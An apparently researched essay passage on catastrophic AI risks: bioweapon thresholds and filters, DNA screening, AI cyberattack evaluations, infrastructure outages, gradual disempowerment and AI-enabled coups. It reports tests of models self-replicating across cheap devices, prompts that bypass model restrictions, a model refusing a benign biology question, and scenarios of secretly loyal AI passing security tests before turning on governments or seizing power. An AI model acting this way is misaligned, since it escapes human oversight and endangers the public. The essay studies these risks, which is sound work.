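AI companies cannot wait for a trial of every new model, so they set thresholds and tighten their safeguards when a model may have reached one. Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. *CB Threat Models* summarises the first, CB-1, as the point at which a model could significantly help people with a basic technical education make and use known weapons capable of catastrophic damage. The second, CB-2, concerns novel weapons. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* records that Anthropic rewrote the CB-2 definition in 2026. The definition used to describe a model helping moderately resourced teams with expert support, but now the model must be able to stand in for world-leading specialists. Anthropic calls the change a clarification, though the new threshold looks harder to meet.

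During 2026 Anthropic placed several models between the two thresholds. In June it judged that Mythos 5 had CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities. According to *Claude Fable 5*, a copy of that assessment, the company called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In September it classified Claude Opus 5.5 the same way. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model says that Opus 5.5 shares several weaknesses with the earlier Mythos 5.1, and that these limit how far Opus 5.5 could replace scarce human experts.

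These findings are compatible with the laboratory trial. The participants resembled the people CB-1 describes, since half had studied or were studying biological sciences, but the models they used were about a year older. The trial has almost no bearing on CB-2, which concerns experts. Anthropic's classification is a judgement about what a model might enable, made partly as a precaution, and outsiders can check only some of the evidence. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an independent assessment of the public evidence, highlights how much the CB-2 decision depends on evaluations that people must run by hand.

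There is also some evidence from real use. In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed five cases in which it had banned working scientists whose requests could have helped develop biological weapons. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* notes that the company could not say the scientists intended harm. The Indian Express' *Anthropic blocks weapons work queries on Claude AI from China, Russia users* describes one case in which Anthropic found signs that the research was for a military body. Anthropic also said that its older models had been too weak to give a skilled user much help with dangerous research, but that its newer ones can handle far more complex work. All five cases involved trained scientists, whom a trial with novices was not designed to study.

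### Safeguards in the models

The Irish Times reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind already use software to block suspicious requests, monitor accounts and vet people who want access to advanced capabilities. Anthropic, for example, sells the same underlying model in two forms. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that anyone can use Fable, which has strong biology safeguards, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos.

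These barriers can fail in ordinary ways. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic left its biological filters off for a group of contractors for 11 months. Nothing suggests that the contractors misused the models, but the filters could not have stopped them if they had tried. Users have also found prompts that bypass models' restrictions, and one expert quoted in SFist compares current protections to a "flimsy wooden fence".

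Stricter filters obstruct legitimate science because the same knowledge may help to make a weapon or a vaccine. In August 2026, Anthropic loosened Fable 5's safeguards so that they blocked about 85% fewer biology requests, though they still barred sensitive fields such as virology (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). The following month, a researcher asked several models a question about preparing clinical samples. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds, while all the open-weight models answered, and an expert rated two of them above the older Claude Opus 5 (*Asking open models about molecular biology*, 2026).

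Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it privately, so its developer cannot monitor its users or stop them from removing its safeguards. A model that answers one harmless question would not necessarily help with a weapon. But if open models continue to approach the capabilities of the best closed ones, safeguards at a few companies will mainly give people time to develop other defences.

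### Screening orders for DNA

Researchers routinely order synthetic DNA from commercial suppliers. A careful supplier compares each order with known pathogens and toxins, and if it finds a match, it investigates the customer before deciding whether to make the DNA. A supplier that skips these checks saves money and may win the order. In *It’s Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Gammack, who runs a supplier that screens its orders, wants the government to make screening compulsory. He also warns that AI can design sequences that don't resemble anything in existing databases, so screening methods have to improve.

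On 5 November 2026, the United States introduced a policy that will require anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research to buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, only from certified suppliers. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will test the screening software, and researchers who break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* points out that the policy does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. Bills before both houses of Congress would extend screening to them.

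Experts quoted in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (Wang, 2026) welcomed the policy but noted that NIST may not have the money to carry it out. The policy also excludes machines that laboratories already own and applies only in the United States. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) describes parallel efforts in the United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand. Hopkins thinks American rules could raise standards elsewhere because foreign suppliers want to sell to American customers. Screening is currently widespread among responsible suppliers but far from universal.

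### Defences after a release

If prevention fails, the number of victims depends partly on how soon anyone notices the outbreak. If infections double every four days, an outbreak detected 16 days earlier will be one-sixteenth the size when health authorities start to respond. Hospitals find many outbreaks by testing patients, and during the COVID-19 pandemic many countries also began testing sewage, mostly for pathogens they already knew about. Detecting a new virus requires methods that can pick up unfamiliar pathogens. After a meeting in June 2026, the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, a group of former American policymakers, called for investment in disease surveillance and diagnostics. The Atlantic Council's *AI is the next major biodefense tech priority* sets out the commission's recommendations, which also include tools for tracing an attack to its source.

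Protective equipment and clean indoor air can slow an outbreak before anyone has identified the pathogen. If each infected person would normally infect three others, measures that prevent more than two-thirds of infections will make the outbreak shrink. Well-fitting respirators protect the person wearing them, while ventilation and filters remove airborne particles from a whole room. Neither would do much against a disease that spreads mainly by a route other than the air. Early in 2020 health workers in many countries ran short of masks, so factories and stockpiles matter as much as the design of the equipment. Clean air takes longer to arrange because owners have to improve their buildings before an outbreak begins. In 2023 ASHRAE, an American engineering society, published a standard for reducing airborne infection indoors, but it binds building owners only where governments adopt it.

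Vaccines take longest, though they can provide lasting protection. Several countries authorised COVID-19 vaccines in December 2020, less than a year after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome. This was unusually fast, but more than a million people had already died. An international coalition of governments and funders now aims to have a vaccine ready within 100 days of identifying a new threat. Even a vaccine that met this target would need factories, trials and people willing to take it. AI might speed up the design stage. In autumn 2026 the United Kingdom set up an AI Biosecurity Lab to support new vaccines and medicines and to prevent misuse. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that the lab has £100 million in public funding, and that OpenAI and Anthropic have promised up to £200 million more.

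Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University whom Wang also quotes, wants governments to spend more on vaccine research and hospital preparedness because these help against both natural and deliberate pandemics. But SFist reported in April 2026 that the Trump administration had cut some biodefence funding and left important federal posts unfilled.

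## Cyberattacks and the failure of power, payments and communications

A cyberattack, unlike a pathogen, does most of its harm by stopping services that people rely on. A hospital that loses mains electricity can run on a generator for as long as it has fuel. To get more, the hospital has to telephone a supplier and pay for a delivery, and the supplier has to fill a tanker at a depot whose pumps also need electricity. If power, payments and communications stay down for longer than the fuel lasts, the hospital loses electricity and its patients are in danger.

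The same dependence slows repairs. Engineers need telephones to coordinate their work, and telephone masts need electricity. Faults also spread from one kind of service to another. CityNews' *The Outage Flu of 2026* (2026) describes how a power fault at a single Google data centre in London on 20 October 2026 affected 38 cloud services. Customers of the payment company Revolut then had trouble using their cards across Europe.

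### One fault in thousands of places

Organisations usually protect themselves by keeping a backup. Suppose a shop can take payments through either of two systems, each of which is down 1% of the time. If they fail independently, both will be down only 0.01% of the time. But if both run in one data centre that is itself down 0.5% of the time, the shop will be unable to take payments at least 50 times as often. The data centre outage is a common-mode failure, because it takes down both systems at once.

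On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty software update. Microsoft estimated that it crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, fewer than 1% of the world's total, but many of them belonged to airlines, hospitals, banks and broadcasters. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but computers that had already crashed could not start properly, and technicians had to repair many of them one at a time. Some repairs required recovery keys stored on servers that had also crashed. CrowdStrike said that about 97% of the affected systems were back six days after the update. By then Delta Air Lines alone had cancelled about 7,000 flights.

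The Amazon Web Services outage of 20 October 2025 began in one group of data centres in Virginia. An error in an automated system left other software unable to find one of Amazon's main databases. Engineers fixed the original error in about three hours, but services that depended on the database had built up their own faults and backlogs, and full recovery took about 15 hours. For part of that time, Amazon's customers could not open support requests. The tracking service Downdetector received more than 17 million reports of problems at over 3,500 companies.

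Several large failures followed in November 2026. Microsoft's email and office services went down for nearly 24 hours, leaving hospitals, transit systems and governments without email. UA.News' *Widespread Disruptions in the U.S. and the "Cyberapocalypse" on November 17* explains that an old software bug, extra traffic and reduced capacity together overloaded Microsoft's servers. At one point, more than 80% of the servers in the affected part of the network were unavailable.

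The next day, a network failure at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped take-offs across the United States for nearly five hours. It affected 17 of the country's 22 main air traffic control centres, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA investigates network failure that grounded flights nationwide*. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, but the roughly 3,500 aircraft in the air at the time all landed safely because some radios and radar still worked.

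These failures were all accidental. They show how far a single fault can spread, but also that people can usually find and correct such faults within hours or days. An attacker could choose the worst moment, hit several shared components at once and interfere with repairs. Such an attack would normally take a large team of skilled people, so it matters that AI systems are increasingly able to carry out attacks alone.

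### What AI can do in a simulated attack

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures this ability with cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. One range, The Last Ones, represents a small company and requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model.

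AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the range in 6 of 10 attempts in May. It also completed Cooling Tower, a range that includes industrial control systems, in 3 of 10. AISI estimates that from late 2024 until Mythos Preview, the length of cyber task that the best models could complete with 80% reliability doubled about every 4.7 months. The newest models beat that trend, but AISI could not tell by how much because only six of its tasks would take a human expert eight hours or more, and these models completed almost all of them.

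In September OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach Critical, the highest level in its risk framework, for cyber capabilities. Under the 2025 version of the framework, a model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal. The rating is OpenAI's own judgement, but outside tests also found a large improvement. The security company Irregular tested models on real, widely sold products with no planted flaws. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that Astra succeeded at 63% of the easy challenges, up from 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and at 30% of the medium ones, up from 15%.

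AISI had been building harder ranges since April. One of them, Zero Energy, took five months to build and had stronger security and no deliberately built way in. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* notes that AISI had expected no model released in 2026 to solve it. On 1 December AISI announced that GPT-6.2 Astra had succeeded in all 12 attempts. Its fastest run took a little over five hours, and a typical one took about 15 hours and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra also succeeded in every run it completed, though it usually needed almost 43 hours, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) concludes that the models found routes into the network that its designers had not intended.

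A simulated network is easier to attack than a well-defended real one. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) adds that Zero Energy had automatic protection on its computers, but nobody was watching for intruders or responding to them. AISI had disabled one important Windows defence for technical reasons, and an error in the network's setup gave the models a better starting position than AISI had planned. During a 15-hour attack on a real company, a security team could notice something odd and disconnect the affected machines.

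Other differences make the real world easier to attack. Many companies run old software they no longer update, and an attacker needs to find only one weak company among thousands. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said Zero Energy may be more secure than many working networks. But Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes him as saying that the results do not prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or evade a capable security team. Zero Energy also imitates an office network, and the evidence that AI could disrupt a power station is weaker because AISI described Cooling Tower as undefended.

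Criminals already use AI against real targets. In January 2026 a Russian-speaking hacker with limited skills used several AI tools to break into more than 600 devices in over 55 countries, according to Amazon researchers cited by KVIA, an American broadcaster. Later in the year an AI-assisted attack made some online services of the UK's Department for Work and Pensions unavailable for days. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) mentions similar attacks on the Canadian government and the European Commission. These cases are evidence that AI makes attacks easier and more common, though none caused a prolonged failure of power or payments.

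### Amodei's warning about a botnet

In November 2026, news reports about the outages repeated a warning from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI agents could soon be capable of "taking over the entire internet with a persistent botnet". A botnet is a network of devices that someone has secretly taken over, often cheap ones such as cameras and television boxes. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* traces the warning to his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Amodei was writing about a group of agents that behaved like those in the Hugging Face attack but were more capable, and he thought such a group could exist within 6 to 12 months.

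Amodei described this as a worry rather than a forecast. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic CEO warns of AI-driven botnet 'swarm' taking over the entire internet* quotes the full sentence, in which he puts the potential damage at hundreds of billions of dollars and expects the scale to increase if AI grows more powerful without safeguards. A loss of that size would be less than 1% of the world's annual output, and the world has recovered from larger losses.

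In October, Anthropic published results from tests of whether AI models could copy themselves from one device to another and run on the combined computing power of many cheap devices. The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026) reports that small models could do many of the separate tasks but could not reliably complete the whole process. Stronger models completed it on a simplified network from which Anthropic had removed some security measures. Anthropic projected that small models might do so by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at the same rate. The experiments did not show that a model could spread by itself through commercial data centres.

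Ciaran Martin, former head of the NCSC, saw signs of "vendor exaggeration" in Anthropic's warning. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, said the likelihood is unknown but not zero, according to Otago Daily Times' *Anthropic warns AI models may soon self-replicate*. Martin is right that a model running on cheap devices in a laboratory is a long way from controlling the internet. A botnet of self-replicating models would also be slow, since parts of the copying could take days. But Anthropic's main concern is that nobody could stop it by switching off one central computer, and that would be true of a slow botnet too.

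It is less clear why a self-copying AI system would cause a blackout, since it would need electricity and working connections to survive. The danger to essential services would come from people using a botnet for sabotage, from accidental overload, or from governments having to disconnect large parts of the network to remove the AI system.

### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

The abilities that help attackers also help defenders, who can find and fix flaws first. AISI staff spent two weeks using leading models to search a test version of their research platform for flaws, and AISI says they found and fixed several real problems, including one that would have let an intruder impersonate other users. Defenders can also give a model their source code and complete records of how their systems work, which outside attackers usually lack.

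After a flaw is found, someone still has to write a fix, check that it does not break anything else and install it on every affected machine. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, it said the model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws. CFR's *Six Reasons Claude Mythos Is an Inflection Point for AI* notes that 99% of them were still undefended at the time.

If attackers need 40 days to exploit a newly announced flaw and a company needs 30 days to test and install the fix, the company finishes ten days before attackers can use the flaw. If AI cuts the attackers' time to 5 days and the company's to 20, the company is exposed for 15 days, even though it is working faster than before. Defenders therefore gain from AI only if it speeds up the whole repair, including the testing and installation that people still do.

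Some organisations are struggling to keep up with repairs to their software. *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026) reports that by October 2026 Bank of America had hired 1,000 contractors to help 3,000 of its own staff repair flaws that Mythos had exposed. Security specialists told Forlini that teams were installing so many patches that they could not always test them fully. *Bank of America CEO explains what is behind recent banking tech outages* (Betz, 2026) reports that Brian Moynihan, the bank's chief executive, blamed this work for recent glitches. A congressional official quoted in *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI* (Tangermann, 2026) said that organisations were trying to install more patches at once than their systems could take.

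That explanation does not fit all of the November outages. Hochstein's *Incidents in the news* (2026) reviewed the public accounts of nine of them and found that only one, at the US National Security Agency, was explicitly linked to repairing security flaws. JPMorgan Chase, for example, mentioned only a software bug in its own hardware systems. Rushed repairs do cause failures, but nobody has shown that they caused most of these outages.

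Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance, a non-profit, expects the flood of repairs to peak and then decline as organisations remove the underlying flaws. He compares the disruption to closing a bridge to mend a crack. His argument is plausible for software that its makers still maintain, but weaker for old industrial equipment, which may run for decades and may need to be shut down for updates. Companies also keep writing new software with new flaws.

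Anthropic and OpenAI have tried to give defenders a head start by restricting their most capable cyber models. How much this helps depends on how soon open-weight models gain similar abilities. In 2025 open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the leading ones on cyber tasks. AISI later found that the gap had narrowed, though its comparison did not include the large improvements of spring 2026. A lead of a few months may be enough for a large bank with thousands of technicians, but a small water company could need years.

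For that reason the NCSC advises organisations to assume that some attacks will succeed. It wants them to fix flaws within hours and to be able to isolate damaged systems while keeping critical services running. Isolating a system can interrupt a service. FedScoop's *Financial regulators defend cyber practices as AI attacks escalate* reports that the US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network took some of its systems offline in late 2026 after an intruder got in.

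### How long recovery takes

On 23 December 2015, attackers took over the control systems of three regional electricity companies in Ukraine and cut off about 225,000 customers. Staff drove to the substations and switched the power back on by hand, restoring it to most customers within six hours. The attackers had damaged some control equipment, and the control centres were still not fully working more than two months later. Staff could restore power before the equipment was repaired because the substations had manual switches and they knew how to use them. A more automated grid, with fewer trained people near its equipment, might have taken much longer to recover.

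A far larger blackout hit mainland Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025. Shortly after midday, rising voltage caused power stations to disconnect one after another, and within seconds almost all of both had lost power. Investigators found no evidence of a cyberattack. Trains stopped, card payments failed, and mobile networks went down as their batteries ran out. Several people died, including a family poisoned by fumes from a generator.

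Restarting a grid after a total blackout is difficult because most power stations need electricity to start. Engineers in Spain and Portugal began with hydroelectric and other stations that can start by themselves, and brought in power from France and Morocco. They then reconnected the network piece by piece, keeping supply and demand in balance so that it did not collapse again. Portugal's main network was back by about midnight, and Spain's by about four in the morning. If the neighbouring countries had also lost power, engineers would have had to rely entirely on the stations that can start by themselves.

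Neither event destroyed much heavy equipment, which is probably the main reason people restored power in hours. Replacing large transformers could have taken far longer, because they weigh hundreds of tonnes, manufacturers build them to order, and delivery can take two years or more. A country with a few spares could replace a few losses. If an attack destroyed dozens of transformers in several countries at once, those countries would compete for orders from the same few factories, some of which might have no power themselves.

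A prolonged blackout across several continents could kill very many people by cutting off water, food and medical supplies. But as Sienicki and Sienicki point out, a communications or financial collapse does not automatically mean extinction. For a collapse to last, something would have to keep people from restarting the grid and replacing what they had lost. An attacker might do that by striking again each time engineers restored a system, and AI agents could make such a campaign cheaper to sustain. Engineers could disconnect the computers and run what they could by hand, as the Ukrainians did, if the equipment was intact and enough people still knew how to operate it.

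## How people could lose control gradually, or to a small group

People could lose control of their future even while basic services and supplies of goods continued as normal. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that this could happen as people delegated more and more to AI, without a sudden jump in AI capability or any AI system seeking power.

An institution that needed fewer people might also be easier for a small group to take over. In 2025, the researcher Tom Davidson and two co-authors described how a leader might stage a coup with AI systems instead of human supporters. Both arguments start from the fact that powerful institutions have always needed many people to cooperate.

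### Why institutions serve people

People deliberately influence markets and governments by voting, striking and boycotting companies. Kulveit and colleagues think that institutions' need for human work matters even more, though this need is easy to overlook because every society has had it. A government or company that depends on people has to keep them reasonably healthy, educated and cooperative, whatever its leaders think of them.

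Someone in a rich country can reliably buy coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas want wages, and the customer has wages to spend. None of them has to care about the others. In the United States, about 60% of GDP goes to workers, and consumer spending equals about 70% of GDP. People therefore do much of the work and choose most of what businesses produce. If AI systems took over the work, most people would lose their main source of income, and businesses would have less reason to make what those people want.

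States depend on people too. Kulveit and colleagues cite the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that needing taxes and soldiers made rulers more responsive to their subjects. Even a dictator needs people to staff the police, and those people can refuse an order.

The argument about culture is more speculative. An ideology that destroys its followers tends to die out with them, but Kulveit and colleagues fear that AI systems could keep one going without human believers. Their example is Sydney, a hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations online, the posts became training data, and other companies' models could later imitate Sydney after a few lines of prompting. The harm was small, and people did most of the spreading, so this is only weak evidence that a culture could survive without people.

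### A state that no longer needs its workers

Most governments still rely heavily on taxing their citizens. Suppose a government collects 80% of its revenue from workers' pay and spending. If it neglected schools or provoked a long general strike, it would lose much of its income. If AI companies instead paid the 80% and workers only 20%, a strike by every worker would put at most a fifth of the revenue at risk, and ministers would have more reason to look after data centres than schools.

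Countries that live on oil, which political scientists call rentier states, give some idea of what might follow. A government that hardly needs to tax its citizens can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite, which leaves everyone else with less leverage. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) claims that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, but this is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments have spent oil money on healthcare, education and public jobs. Those two countries are better evidence that a state can provide for its citizens while giving them little political influence.

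Researchers also dispute whether oil causes dictatorship. The political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo found in 2011 that countries did not generally become more authoritarian as they relied more on oil and minerals. Norway was a democracy when it discovered oil and has remained one. But Norway still taxes its workers and staffs its courts and army with people, so its example doesn't show what would happen if a state didn't need people's taxes or labour.

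Suppose the government in the example replaces lost wages with a monthly payment to everyone, funded by a tax on AI companies. Nobody goes hungry, but citizens now depend for their income on a government that hardly depends on them. A minister who wanted to silence critics could threaten to stop their payments. Kulveit and colleagues call this "shifting the burden", because the state has to make up for an economy that no longer needs people just as its own reasons to serve them are weakening.

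Voters could elect someone else, but by then AI companies might have enough money to sway campaigns, and voters might get most of their news from those companies' systems. If AI had drafted most of the law, people might need AI to understand what the government was allowed to do. They could still protest, but police could use AI surveillance to anticipate demonstrations, and an automated police force would have few people who might refuse to break up a protest.

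The progress of such a process would be hard to measure. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of GDP, the proportion of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, and the complexity of new laws. Wages might mislead, because in one simplified model they rise at first and then collapse before AI can do every task. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) says that even within military AI, researchers need a formal framework to clearly define gradual disempowerment. Without a definition, almost any new use of AI could seem to confirm the argument.

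*Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that the chatbot might distort users' beliefs, values or actions. It found severe potential for such distortion in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Those individual users could still stop and think for themselves, so their situation differs from a permanent loss of influence across society. But the paper suggests the two may be linked, because teams that rely heavily on AI might outcompete people working without it, and their work might drift away from what people value long before AI could do the whole job.

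### How small disruptions could add up

The society that Kulveit and colleagues fear might be rich and orderly, but the one that the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh describes in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) becomes steadily more fragile. She calls an existential risk decisive if it comes from an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a superintelligence seizing the world's resources. She calls it accumulative if smaller disruptions make society less resilient until an event triggers a collapse from which people cannot recover.

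To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an identical shock hits a country every three months and does one unit of damage. If people repair half of the remaining damage each month, only an eighth is left when the next shock arrives, and the total never exceeds about 1.14 units. If they repair only 10% a month, 73% is left each time, and the damage builds up towards 3.7 units. If institutions stop working at 3 units, the sixth shock, though no larger than the first, will bring them down.

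Kasirzadeh's main scenario is set in 2040. Fabricated videos and personalised propaganda have ruined public debate, surveillance is everywhere, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts power across three continents. Markets crash, people riot because they no longer trust officials, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars while governments struggle with crises at home.

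Blackouts on three continents are too large a trigger for this story, because they would be a disaster even for a healthy society. The scenario therefore does not show how much the earlier damage contributed. A better illustration of her idea would be a regional blackout that engineers would once have fixed in a day but that now led to months of disorder.

To support the accumulative hypothesis, researchers would have to show that societies were taking longer to recover from shocks of similar size, partly because of AI. More outages would not be enough, because they might only reflect more faults. Researchers would also need to find harm in one area slowing repairs in another, as when people who have seen too many fake videos ignore genuine emergency instructions. The Microsoft and FAA failures of November 2026 do not show the slowing recovery that Kasirzadeh's argument requires, because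 engineers restored both services within about a day.

The hypothesis also needs evidence of a threshold beyond which decline reinforces itself. *Predictive Assistance and the Temporal Dynamics of Exploratory Compression* (2026) shows mathematically how such a threshold could arise. In its model, people stay adaptable by exploring problems for themselves, and AI assistance can replace that practice. Once their ability to adapt falls below a minimum, it keeps falling. Their current performance may look good throughout, but it is a poor guide to how they would cope with a new situation.

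Farming is a possible example. *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an expert assessment, warns that a failure could spread quickly through a food system that relied on AI for irrigation, pest control or logistics. It also warns that using AI can lead to the loss of local knowledge. Farmers might then lack the skills to manage without it. This is plausible, but nobody has established where such a threshold lies for a farm, let alone for civilisation. Kasirzadeh acknowledges that researchers must still identify thresholds and warning signs, and test the idea in simulations.

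She also considers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity's prospects. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and points to COVID-19, which quickly turned from a local outbreak into a global emergency. The pandemic is good evidence that crises can spread fast, but not that recovery would be impossible, since world output was above its 2019 level again by 2021.

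### How a small group could seize power

In December 2024 President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Citizens gathered to obstruct them, and some soldiers carried out their orders half-heartedly. Legislators got inside and voted to end martial law less than three hours after he declared it. The attempt failed partly because it depended on people who were reluctant to cooperate.

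Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-enabled coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove this obstacle, even in established democracies. A head of government could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only that leader. Human soldiers may refuse an illegal order, but an AI system will refuse only if its developers have designed it to.

The head of an AI company might train systems to be secretly loyal to him. Military robots with this loyalty could pass every security test, then turn on the government after the army had deployed them. If AI systems helped build their successors, they might pass the loyalty on. He would not need to hold public office, and the officials who bought the robots might not know anything was wrong.

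A few insiders might also have sole access to AI far better than anyone else's at hacking, persuasion, strategy and designing weapons. They could spend months using it to gain influence before attempting a coup. Restricting access to the strongest cyber models may make this easier, because fewer outsiders would have the same abilities.

A plot that needed fewer people would be much easier to keep secret. If a coup required 1,000 people and each had an independent 1% chance of exposing it, the chance that nobody would expose it is less than one in 20,000. With ten people, it would be about 90%. These figures are only an illustration, because real conspirators influence one another, but replacing most of the participants with AI could make a coup easier to keep secret even if the remaining few were no more loyal.

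Developers' policies forbid their models from helping with illegitimate seizures of power. *PowerBench* (2026) tests how much models help users who want to shift power, and whether this depends on the user's nationality, the language of the request or the people who would be affected. Such tests can reveal weak or biased refusals, but not whether a coup would succeed. Refusals also offer little protection against insiders who can retrain the model.

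Davidson and his co-authors describe systems more capable than today's. No AI system can yet replace an army or a civil service, and plotters might still face rival companies, local police and foreign governments. They would also have to trust their own AI. A comment on *AI-enabled coups* points out that plotters could not easily use people to control the AI systems during the coup, so systems with their own goals might take power for themselves.

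### Voting, regulation and ownership

Institutions sometimes serve people they do not need economically. Democratic governments spend heavily on pensioners, who do little paid work, partly because pensioners vote. Votes could protect people without jobs in the same way, as long as whoever controlled the AI systems still obeyed election results. Voters have the best chance to make sure of this while governments and companies still depend on them.

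People may also resist. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that makes matters worse but omit feedback that would slow the process. He expects people who lose work or autonomy to organise, as English textile workers did when they broke machines in 1811 and 1812. Many of the workers now at risk are highly skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise.

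This is a serious gap in both accounts, though Jedlička accepts that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. Hollywood writers did better in 2023, when their strike won limits on the use of AI. But the strike worked because the studios still needed writers. Resistance therefore gives us good reason to doubt that people would drift passively into disempowerment, but less reason to think they could reverse it after losing their leverage.

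Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to defeat many attempts to keep people involved. A company that insisted on human approval for every decision might lose customers to a faster rival, and the more a rule cost companies, the harder they would try to get around it. This is not inevitable, because a rule that binds every competitor puts none of them at a disadvantage. Airlines would save money by flying with one pilot, but regulators require at least two on large passenger aircraft, and the industry has operated under that rule for decades.

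No regulator has similar authority over rival armies. A general who kept people in charge of every decision might lose to an opponent who did not, so the argument from competition is strongest in war. Jedlička expects the United States, China and the European Union to adopt AI at different speeds because their institutions differ, which would make a uniform, worldwide loss of human influence less likely. Kulveit and colleagues worry that countries that held back would become weaker, so the most powerful economies would be those where people had the least influence.

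Another objection is that people could live on what they own. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* calls the economic argument "unconvincing as stated", because some humans would still earn a large income from capital after wages had disappeared. In *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment* (2025), Beren Millidge replies that England's landed aristocracy owned a great deal when the industrial revolution began but still lost power to entrepreneurs.

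Suppose someone's assets grow by 3% a year while the economy grows by 20%. After 20 years they are 80% richer, but their share of the economy is less than a twentieth of what it was. They could avoid this by holding shares in all the fast-growing companies, if those companies sold shares to the public. But most people own little, so owning capital might preserve the influence of only a wealthy minority.

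Owners also need other people to respect their property. David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, told the interviewer Rob Wiblin that kings who once owned everything ended up as figureheads. He thinks something similar could happen to humans who legally owned a vast machine economy but neither ran it nor contributed to it. But he said this was "definitely not a foregone conclusion", because keeping humans alive might be very cheap and their property rights might survive.

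### What would make the loss permanent

A measurement of how little influence people have at one moment cannot show that they will never win it back.

Kulveit and colleagues give a reason to expect that a loss of control would be permanent. Past oppressive systems relied on human workers and soldiers, and eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic human needs. An automated state might not have this weakness. It could have others, such as faulty software, scarce materials or conflict with another state, and any of these might give people a chance to regain control.

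People's chances of preventing or reversing a gradual loss of control depend heavily on whether they can still get honest help from AI. If AI systems reliably did what their users asked, citizens could ask which policies would cost them their influence and how to undo the damage. They would still have to agree on a plan and carry it out against anyone who benefited from the existing arrangement. If the systems hid the problem or refused to help, people might not recognise what they had lost, and the process would more closely resemble an AI takeover.

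A dictatorship established with AI would also need to last. *PowerBench* cites work that divides extreme concentration of power into acquisition, disempowerment and entrenchment. Proof that AI could help someone seize a capital would mainly concern acquisition. Many dictatorships have ended when the ruler died, the army changed sides or the country lost a war. AI soldiers might never change sides, and AI systems might keep enforcing a ruler's instructions after his death. Even without such help, North Korea's ruling family has held power since 1948.

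But North Korea is only one country, and to deprive humanity of its future, a regime would have to control the whole world or coexist indefinitely with others that were equally secure against their own people. Otherwise a freer country might outlast it, defeat it or help its citizens to rebel. The ruler's heirs might also fight over who was entitled to command the AI systems.

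## Job losses, falling tax revenue and financial crashes

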